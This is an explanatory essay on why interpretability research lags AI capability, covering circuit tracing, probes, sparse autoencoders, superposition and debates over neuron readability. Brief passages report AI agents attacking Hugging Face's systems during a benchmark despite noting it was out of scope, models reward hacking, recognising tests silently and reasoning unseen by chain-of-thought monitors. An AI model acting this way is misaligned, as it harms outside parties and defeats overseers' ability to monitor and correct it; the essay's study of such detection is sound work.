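# Why interpretability research trails AI capabilities, and how far current disputes over frontier AI turn on it

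## What is interpretability research trying to find out?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. The models are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions that take in text or images as numbers and produce an answer. An engineer with a copy of the network can look up every number in it and still not know why it gave one answer rather than another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says of these networks that "nobody really knows how they work internally" in the introduction to its list of interpretability papers. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that every company that builds frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) now has a team working on the problem.

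### Why the weights do not explain the answer

A programmer who wants a payroll program to deduct tax writes a line that deducts tax. When the program deducts too much, someone can find the line and fix it. A neural network has no such line. It consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers, and each neuron does a small sum. In the image networks where much of this research began, the sum is roughly

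a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the outputs of neurons in the layer before, the w's are the weights on the connections, and b is a constant. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the weights 0.5 and −0.25, and b is zero, the neuron outputs 0.75. That is a full description of what the neuron did, and it tells nobody what 0.75 stands for. A large language model does billions of sums like this for every word it produces.

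A network's weights start out random. During training, a program gives the network a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers choose the network's layout, the data and the training procedure, but not the weights. The rules the finished network uses to get from question to answer are a by-product of training. "You're sort of growing it," Alex Mallen of the safety organisation Redwood Research told VandeHei and Allen.

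Training can produce methods quite unlike anything a person would have written. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many institutions, describes a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and carry. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal down into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. The review also points out that developers need to design the training process but do not need to understand what comes out of it. A company can therefore build a more capable model without having understood the last one.

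### One prompt, step by step

Large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that reads a text and adds to it one piece at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens inside one of them, Anthropic's lightweight Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it correctly completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

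The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, and every layer reads from it and adds its result to it. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another's. The model needs them here because it has to produce the answer after the last word, "is", and everything useful is earlier in the sentence. The other kind of layer, called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, contains the neurons and works on each position separately. At the end, the model turns the stream at the last position into a score for every token it knows, and "Austin" gets the highest score.

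A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it turns an input into an output. They change from prompt to prompt, unlike the weights, which stay fixed. Most interpretability methods work by reading or changing activations.

The answer "Austin" doesn't show whether the model went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or met a similar sentence in training and memorised the ending. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues needed units with recognisable meanings. Single neurons were not much help, because many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. So the team trained a second network to imitate the MLP layers using 30 million features in place of the neurons, with only a few active at any moment. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations. The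 researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them. Some features corresponded to Dallas, some to Texas, and some to being about to name a capital.

They then traced which features increased the activation of others on this prompt. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes the procedure in full. Researchers use "circuit" to mean a set of connected components that carries out an identifiable computation. Here, "Dallas" fed into "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together pushed the model towards "Austin". The two-step explanation was therefore correct, but so was a version of the other one, because the model also used a direct shortcut to the answer.

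The diagram describes an imperfect imitation of Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses, which they still had to test on Claude itself.

### Ablation, steering and probes

The basic test is ablation, in which researchers switch off part of a model and see what changes. Lindsey and colleagues went further and pushed groups of features below zero. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model finished the sentence with something that was not a capital. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off individual neurons and found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after many of them are changed, so an unchanged answer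 does not prove that the missing neuron was irrelevant.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations. The Dallas study has a neat case. The researchers ran a matching prompt about Oakland, noted which features stood for California, and then went back to the Dallas prompt, where they turned the Texas features down and the California features up. The model answered "Sacramento". It is hard to see why that would work unless the model really did use an intermediate step for the state. (Some swaps needed a stronger push, and these were the ones where the substitute was not a US state.)

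A probe is a more modest tool. Researchers collect activations from cases where some property is present and cases where it is absent, then train a simple classifier to tell them apart. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for reward hacking, which means getting the reward for a task by cheating instead of doing it. Probes like these can run while the model works. But Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe detects correlations. A "Texas" probe might find Texas in the activations on the Dallas prompt even if nothing later in the network used it. Testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention like the California swap.

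A probe also requires a concept that somebody has already thought of. Sharkey and colleagues contrast this concept-based approach with reverse engineering, where researchers break the network into parts and then ask what each part does. Reverse engineering is far more laborious, but unlike probing, it can uncover a mechanism that no one was looking for, such as the Fourier method for clock arithmetic.

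### Two ways of checking a model without looking inside

Most testing of AI models does not use interpretability. In a behavioural evaluation, testers judge a model by its outputs alone. Much as VandeHei and Allen describe, they give the model a task, as they might a person, and watch what it does. This needs no theory of how networks compute, and it measures what people ultimately care about. Its weakness is that testers learn only about the situations they tried.

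Another source of evidence is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In July 2026, for example, a group of OpenAI's agents, given a coding benchmark to solve, attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Investigators later read in one agent's reasoning: "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope." The agent went ahead anyway. That sentence makes it much harder to explain the attack as the result of a misread instruction, and it would not have appeared in a log of the agent's actions.

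But a model can do a lot of reasoning that it doesn't write down. In the Dallas example, the intermediate step, "Texas", appears only in the activations, not in the output. Models seem to be doing more of this unwritten reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey classes both outputs and written reasoning as black-box evidence, and contrasts them with white-box methods, which use a model's weights or activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the newer white-box tools, which identifies the concepts a model is on the verge of expressing, and finds among them reasoning that does not appear in what the model writes.

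White-box methods require access to the model's internals, which outsiders often lack, and a human or another model still has to decide what the activations mean. A tester who sees a model break a rule can report it with far less interpretation.

### Where the field came from

Earlier interpretability research had more modest goals. Sharkey and colleagues describe one line of work that builds models simple enough to read, such as decision trees, and another that asks which parts of an input led a network to a decision. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that seeks the actual steps by which a network computes its output, took shape in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and made three claims that they called speculative: that features are the basic units of networks, that weights join features into circuits, and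 that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Their strongest evidence was a family of neurons that respond to curves. They understood these neurons well enough to set the weights of a replacement by hand, and the replacement behaved much like the original. They also showed a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, an early sign of trouble, although Cammarata has since argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field drew the wrong lesson from such cases. In December 2021 Elhage and colleagues extended this work to language models, comparing their goal to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The transformers they managed to reverse-engineer had at most two layers and no MLP layers, while GPT-3, a large model of the time, had 96 layers and did include MLP layers.

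### Four grades of understanding

The original ambition was to recover the source code in full, and by Lindsey's account this remained the main focus of Anthropic's team until about a year ago. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding more loosely, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. This definition covers a wide range, from practical tools such as a probe that catches cheating to prediction on arbitrary inputs, which nobody can offer for a frontier model. It helps to split the range into four grades, because the complaint that interpretability lags behind AI means something different at each.

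The lowest grade is *reading one property* of a model, such as whether it is cheating or whether it represents Texas. Research lags here when it has too few dependable probes for the properties people want to watch, or has them only for last year's model. More work of a familiar kind would reduce this shortage.

*Explaining one behaviour* is more demanding, because researchers must identify the steps that led to an output and check them by intervention. The Dallas circuit meets this standard, as does a result on rhyme from the same study. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had begun that line. At this grade, lagging means that models acquire behaviours faster than researchers can explain them, which leaves a backlog. The backlog looks large, since Lindsey and colleagues got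 satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, and even those explanations capture a small fraction of what the model was doing.

*Predicting behaviour in new situations* means saying what a model will do where no one has tested it. Olah and colleagues proposed a small version of this as the mark of a real explanation. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to say in advance what will change if the weights change. Predicting the behaviour of a whole model is much harder, and a good explanation of one case is not enough. The rhyme study found planned words in only about half of the poems, and its authors could not tell whether the model had not planned the others or their tools had missed it. They suspect that the mechanisms they found operate elsewhere too, but say they cannot guarantee it. Interpretability lags at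 this grade because models work on long and unfamiliar tasks, while the explanations cover single short prompts. This grade probably matters most for safety, since assurances about a model concern situations that have not happened yet. A probe or a long record of tests can also support predictions without an explanation, but there is then less reason to expect the pattern to hold somewhere new.

The last grade is *a complete account of the computation*, the readable source code that the original plan aimed for. No frontier model of any age has such an account, so it makes little sense to count the lag in months. The nearest thing is on a much smaller scale. Cammarata, who is optimistic about the field, retrained InceptionV1 with an improved design and calls the result the first non-trivial network "I feel I mostly understand". The original network dates from the mid-2010s and only sorts pictures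 into categories.

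## How far does understanding trail capability, and how can that be measured?

Saying that interpretability trails AI capability means comparing two kinds of progress. Researchers publish rates of improvement for capability, although the rates differ. They also have several measures of progress in interpretability, but it is hard to turn any of them into a rate.

### How fast capability is improving

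One approach is to track the price of a fixed level of performance. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest price, at different dates, of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question. The 13-fold rate is an average, because the price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye also call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

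*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well a model chooses experiments, a skill closer to AI development itself. Each of its eight open-ended research tasks had a budget of 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming in every run. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task served as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that baseline, though with only eight tasks the uncertainty is wide (the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

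The same runs give a much slower rate if one ignores computing time and looks only at the quality of the final result. By that measure, performance relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Models also still fall short on ordinary office work. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the research group tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

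So capability doesn't improve at a single rate either. But each of these tests has a fixed target, such as an answer key or a human result to beat, and researchers can give a new model the same test as an old one.

### Counting features

The best-known numbers in interpretability come from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes a dictionary of 16 million features. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the count for Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, at over 30 million.

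Nobody knows how many features a model contains in total, so such a count can't show what share of them is understood. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would make the share 3% at best. OpenAI wrote that a full map of a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features. Sixteen million is 1.6% of a billion and 0.0016% of a trillion. Estimates from 2026 also conflict, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) argues that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.

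The count is also unreliable. OpenAI admitted that many of the features it found activated with no clear pattern. Others have explanations that sound right but are too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, describes a feature that is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". Explaining this feature as "the word *stop*" would score highly on an automated test, because the explanation covers every case in which the feature is active. The test gives too little weight to other uses of "stop", where the explanation wrongly predicts activity. This kind of error gets worse as dictionaries grow, because their features become more specific.

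### Running the model on its reconstruction

A more demanding test is to make the model depend on the dictionary. Researchers take the activations x at one layer, let the autoencoder compress them into a few active features and rebuild an approximation x̂, and then run the rest of the model on x̂. In the version that Gao and colleagues used,

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

where TopK keeps the k largest feature values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the W's and b to make the squared difference between x and x̂ small. If the dictionary contains what the model needs, the model should predict text nearly as well as before.

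Whether it does depends a great deal on the scale. Researchers measure prediction by loss, which is lower when the model predicts better, and they used to report the share of the loss "recovered":

(L_zeroed − L_reconstructed) / (L_zeroed − L_original)

Here L_zeroed is the loss when researchers replace the activations with zeros. OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2% on this measure. But zeros at that point in the model damage its performance so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the original loss is 2.0 and the zeroed loss is 12.0, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.18 scores 98.2%. The remaining 0.18 may still matter, because once a model is good, developers need much more computing power to lower its loss by even a small amount.

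Gao and colleagues therefore asked how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicts as badly as GPT-4 does when running on the autoencoder's reconstructions of its activations. For the same autoencoder that scored 98.2%, the answer was 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made the same complaint about the best autoencoders of the time, and added that the damage comes from inserting just one of them at one layer. Studying circuits requires inserting several, which could degrade the model further. In replies, Gao agreed that the older measure gives "misleadingly big numbers", and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cautioned that the conversion into computing power is hard to do well.

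Even a perfect reconstruction score would not show how much a person understands. An autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation by giving each one its own entry, without explaining any of them.

In the 2024 paper, Gao and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a series of increasingly large models built like GPT-4. With the number of active features held constant, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy, and enlarging the dictionary improved accuracy less. A team that keeps using a dictionary of the same size will therefore understand less of each larger model. Larger dictionaries also need more training text. For GPT-4, the amount grew roughly as the size of the dictionary to the power 0.65, so a dictionary ten times as large needed about four and a half times as much.

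### Hours per prompt

Understanding can also be measured by the share of prompts that circuit tracing, the method behind the Dallas example, can explain, and by the work each explanation takes. The share was about a quarter. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic reported that each explanation took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

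The success rate is hard to generalise. The researchers judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and a rate for short prompts is weak evidence about a long coding session. The hours are a more promising measure, since someone could in principle track how many an explanation takes from year to year, much as Roodman and Bye track the cost of a correct answer. That would require a fixed list of behaviours to explain and an agreed standard for having explained one, which is hard to set when nobody has the true explanation of a frontier model to compare with. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* suggests that NIST, the US standards institute, start developing metrics for interpretability, but concedes that this may be premature.

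### Larger models, less depth

The figures for GPT-4 and for circuit tracing are now history. Since then, researchers have moved quickly to more capable models. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which lists its team's papers by date, supplies most of this timeline:

| Date | Model studied | What researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | A one-layer transformer | A large set of readable features |
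| May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Millions of features, some relevant to safety |
| June 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million features at one layer |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Step-by-step traces of single prompts |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Written descriptions of activations, which Anthropic used in an audit before release |

Interpretability research took only 31 months to get from a toy model to a frontier model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in ordinary prose, and a second copy, cut off at the layer under study, to rebuild the activation from that prose alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is equivalent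 to always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect reconstruction.

The new figure measures how close the numbers are, whereas OpenAI's 10% measured how well the model performed when it ran on them, so the new figure doesn't show an improvement. The descriptions usually get the general theme of a passage right, but they can get details wrong. Given a passage about a royal dynasty, a description may name a king whom the passage never mentions.

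Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rhyme experiment with the newer model. At the end of the couplet's first line, the descriptions already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers rewrote them to be about a mouse, converted the change into a direction and steered the model with it, and the rhyme changed about half the time. This is good evidence that Opus 4.6 plans its rhymes too. It identifies what the model represents at one point, and leaves out most of how the model arrived there. (For some of their other cases, they did trace circuits in Opus 4.6 as a check.)

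Other reading tools are improving. Gurnee and colleagues introduced a tool for finding concepts a model is about to express. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, refined it, mostly by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings. On their own tests, the new version found intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably.

By contrast, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied in depth why a model gives wrong answers when the user hints at a harmful purpose. They wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly, but only 48.1% when a statement of harmful intent came first. They found that features for detecting harm combined with a refusal feature to steer the model's attention away from the correct option. When they suppressed that single refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%. This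 is a proper explanation supported by an intervention, but it covers one behaviour in a two-option quiz, in the same lightweight model that Anthropic's researchers had been tracing eight months earlier.

### Amodei's forecasts, twenty months on

Amodei's April 2025 essay describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035), interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, like an MRI scan. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On his dates, AI that capable might arrive three to nine years before interpretability could reliably diagnose its problems.

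The Federation of American Scientists' memo also says that interpretability trails capability, but its estimate of 5 to 10 years comes from Amodei, so it isn't independent evidence on the timing.

As of December 2026, Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses" looks too early at worst, and its window has another year to run. Opus 5.5 beats a strong human baseline at choosing experiments, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. But a country of geniuses should presumably also pass Epoch AI's test for an ordinary employee, which no model had done by November.

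Only the 2027 goal can be compared with events so far, because the scanner isn't due until 2030 at the earliest. Anthropic's tools helped diagnose faults in Opus 4.6 before its release, including cases where the model represented a situation as a test without writing that it was one. The tools can therefore detect some problems, but whether they detect most is unclear because nobody knows how many there are. Amodei describes one way around this, in which one team plants a fault in a model and other teams try to find it. Several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. Lindsey, writing in December 2026, still treats improving and testing white-box monitoring as urgent work, so Anthropic has probably not met its goal yet.

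### Where the lag is real

Researchers can read a single property of a new model with hardly any delay. Anthropic had a tool running on Opus 4.6 before the model's public release. It is less clear how far the readings can be trusted, and the need for them is growing because, as Lindsey notes, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The lag in explaining behaviour is much clearer. *TasteVal* allowed a model up to 120 hours on a single research task, while in 2025 a person needed hours to trace how a model processed one short prompt. AI progress should narrow this gap somewhat, because researchers already use AI systems to label features. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found it extremely expensive to have GPT-4 check whether explanations were too broad. If prices for such work fell at Roodman and Bye's average rate, the same check would have cost less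 than a hundredth as much two years later. Even so, cheaper labels don't explain how the features work together over a long task.

It is less clear that interpretability *improves* more slowly than capability. The two have no common unit of measurement, and interpretability researchers did not take long to go from studying a one-layer transformer to studying Opus 4.6. The strongest evidence for a widening gap is that larger models need larger dictionaries, but that finding comes from one method applied to one family of models.

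None of these yardsticks measures how well researchers can predict what a model will do in a new situation. A team could double its count of features, halve its hours per prompt and raise its reconstruction score without getting any better at such predictions.

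## Why is a trained network hard to read?

For years, most interpretability researchers thought neurons were the wrong unit for reading a network, which is why they count features instead. Neurons are the obvious place to start because each one outputs a single number, so a researcher can collect the texts that make this number large and look for what they have in common. Often nobody could find anything the texts shared. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. That year, Anthropic rated neurons in a one-layer language model by hand. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis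 about what it did.

When a polysemantic neuron, like the one that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, has a high activation, it could mean either thing. Its connections are ambiguous too. A strong weight from this neuron to one that detects wheels makes sense for cars, but the same connection also carries the signal for cats. So even someone with a full list of what each neuron responds to can't work out a circuit from the weights.

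### Fitting in more features than neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered the explanation of polysemanticity that much of the field adopted. Its superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. The paper used models small enough for polysemanticity to be fully understood, and found that it arose because the models were storing extra features in this way.

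The geometry makes this plausible. A layer with d neurons produces d numbers, which mark a point in d-dimensional space, and a feature is a direction in that space. If features had to be exactly perpendicular to one another, the layer could represent only d of them, but it can represent far more if they only have to be *nearly* perpendicular.

To see how many, measure the overlap between two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are the same. Pick N directions at random. For any two of them, the chance that the overlap is larger than some small number ε, in either direction, is at most

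2e^(−dε²/2)

There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that *any* pair overlaps by more than ε is less than N²e^(−dε²/2). If that is no more than 1, at least one choice of N directions must have no pair that overlaps too much. This holds as long as

N ≤ e^(dε²/4)

The number of dimensions is in the formula's exponent, so the room for features grows exponentially with it. With 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a mid-sized language model, and overlaps of up to 0.1, the formula guarantees room for about 28,000 directions. Doubling the dimensions squares that number, to about 784 million.

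The cost is interference. Take the smallest case, three features in a layer with only two neurons, with the directions spaced 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

comma = (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap between any two of the three directions is cos 120°, or −0.5. To measure how strongly "cat" is present, the network multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number for "cat" and adds the results. If only "cat" is active, the reading is 1, which is correct. If "car" is also active, the overlap lowers the reading to 0.5. If all three are active, they cancel out and the reading is 0.

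How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others. When "cat" is active, the chance that at least one of the other two is also active is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, so the reading is exactly right about 90% of the time. If each feature were active half the time, the reading would be wrong in 75% of cases. Most features of text are rare (few sentences relate to Texas, for example), so superposition suits them.

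A network can also remove some of the interference. When only "car" is active, the reading for "cat" is −0.5, and a neuron that can't output less than zero turns this into 0. A neuron that fires whenever the reading is above 0.25 would detect "cat" correctly unless all three features are active.

The same example shows why superposition would make neurons hard to read. The first neuron goes up for cats and down for both cars and commas. A researcher who looked at that neuron alone would see a mix of unrelated responses, even though each of the three features is clear on its own. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two neurons stored just two features along the diagonals, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each neuron would respond to both features, but the features wouldn't interfere with each other. So counting polysemantic neurons isn't enough to tell whether a network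 uses superposition.

### Recovering the features

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find the directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, proposed the sparse autoencoder for this. The version that Gao and colleagues applied to GPT-4 keeps a fixed number of active features. The original version instead makes activity costly:

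z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

Here x is the list of activations, and z holds the strengths of the m features in the dictionary. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and training keeps its length at 1. The code in *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* follows these steps for a small open model, turning 4,096 activations into 16,384 features.

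The autoencoder's loss has two parts. The first penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises the total strength of the features used, with λ setting the balance. Without the second part, the loss would not favour a sensible description over others that rebuild the activations equally well. In the two-neuron example, the activations (1, 0) could mean "cat" at strength 1, or "cat" at strength 2 with "car" and "comma" at strength 1 each, since the extra parts cancel. Both descriptions rebuild the activations perfectly, but the feature penalty is λ for the first description and 4λ for the second.

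This worked well enough in 2023 to change the direction of the field. Anthropic extracted more than 4,000 features from the 512 neurons of its one-layer model, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. The median feature scored 12 on the scale where the median neuron scored 0.

### What the autoencoder gets wrong

The penalty that makes an autoencoder's features readable also makes it underestimate their strength. If a feature's true strength is 1, the autoencoder's estimate is the value of z that minimises (1 − z)² + λz, where λ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at z = 1 − λ/2, so a λ of 0.2 gives an estimate of 0.9. Replacing the penalty with a fixed number of features removes this bias, but researchers have to choose the number, and some passages will contain more features than it allows.

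A larger problem is the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't rebuild. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of 2024 makes a model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq also pointed out that an autoencoder might capture only 10% of a model's features and still raise its loss by a small fraction of a unit, because a rare feature hardly affects average performance. This is a problem for safety research because a model's tendency to deceive its developers, for example, might also show up rarely.

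The features that the dictionary does contain may not match the model's own. Suppose a model has one direction for animals and another, perpendicular to it, for elephants, and that any mention of an elephant activates both at strength 1. A faithful dictionary would use two features here, with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. But the autoencoder can reduce the penalty to 1.41λ by representing elephants with a single feature whose direction is halfway between the two. At strength 1.41, this feature rebuilds the activations perfectly, and the "animal" feature no longer activates when the animal is an elephant. Researchers call this absorption, and it is hard to spot because "animal" still looks like a good label for all the texts that activate the feature. If a "deception" feature had stopped activating for one common kind of deception in this way, a monitor that relied on it would miss every case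 of that kind.

Features also split as the dictionary grows. A small dictionary may have one feature for mathematics, while a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry, and a still larger one divides those. No size is obviously right, so OpenAI's count of 16 million features for GPT-4 partly reflects the dictionary size it chose.

Autoencoders have also given poor results on practical tasks. Claflin argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that they consistently fail to eliminate polysemanticity even when they rebuild activations well. Claflin attributes this to networks using the same activations to store both which features are present and how they combine, while autoencoders look only for the former.

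An autoencoder rebuilds a network's activations by scaling directions and adding them up. This makes sense if a larger amount of one direction means more of the same feature, and if adding two directions gives both features together. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) questions both assumptions. Hewitt trained a single steering direction that made a language model perform four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it was applied. Hewitt also found pairs of directions that each steered the model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated third task.

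One objection is that Hewitt searched for these directions, and the model may never use them on its own. Hewitt replies that there is no reason to consider an autoencoder's directions more natural. That seems a fair challenge to anyone who treats every direction as a feature. But Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave as the hypothesis predicts, and the experiments don't show how often a model's ordinary activations break the rule. If they always broke it, the swap from Texas to California in the Dallas example would be hard to explain.

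### Cammarata's case against superposition

In October 2026, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons were readable all along. Cammarata had helped produce some of the classic evidence for superposition and now thinks the field, Cammarata included, misread it.

One piece of that evidence was a circuit in *Zoom In*, in which a neuron that detected cars appeared to feed into neurons that mostly detected dogs. Olah and Cammarata, who found the circuit in 2019, concluded that the network was storing the car among the dog neurons so that a later layer could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. The circuit was also the only one of its kind that the team published or that Cammarata ever saw, and to Cammarata's knowledge nobody else has published one.

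The other main evidence was the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost no neuron made sense. Cammarata blames the network's design, which made its later layers learn badly, and the weak tools of the time. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with later improvements to the design, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

Cammarata then trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes, which is probably the essay's best test of the superposition hypothesis. If networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should do this most. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. One neuron responded to many kinds of car, and larger versions replaced it with several neurons for particular kinds. This is strong evidence about image classifiers of this design. A language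 model has to store far more unrelated facts, so it may have a greater need to share neurons among them.

For language models, Cammarata relies on an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Neurons in the older image networks never output negative numbers, but those in modern language models can, and a neuron's positive and negative outputs may do different jobs. Cammarata therefore counts each neuron's positive and negative sides, or poles, separately. By this estimate, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

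Cammarata traces many of the apparent oddities to how neurons grow during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron would think that detecting "iy" and detecting "do it yourself" were unrelated jobs. Other apparent oddities came from the tool used to study the neurons. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that it was often detecting that the *next* word would be "boat". The tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier words.

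The 90% figure depends on several choices. Counting poles separately makes a neuron with one function on each side look monosemantic, though an older study might have called it polysemantic. The figure also depends on how weak an activation can be before it stops counting, and whether the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing or two. Cammarata acknowledges this and asks readers to treat the number as a rough guide.

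### Other evidence that neurons are readable

Several months before Cammarata returned to neurons, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's activity requires no more neurons than it does sparse autoencoder features. They then traced circuits through the neurons themselves, without an autoencoder.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap gave a good reason why neurons might have looked harder to interpret than they are. Earlier studies mostly examined what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap also examined what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, responds to questions about password cracking and about the Gospels, so it looks polysemantic. In both cases, it adds the name "John". John the Ripper is a password-cracking tool, and John is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated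 description of what activates the neuron did not mention the name.

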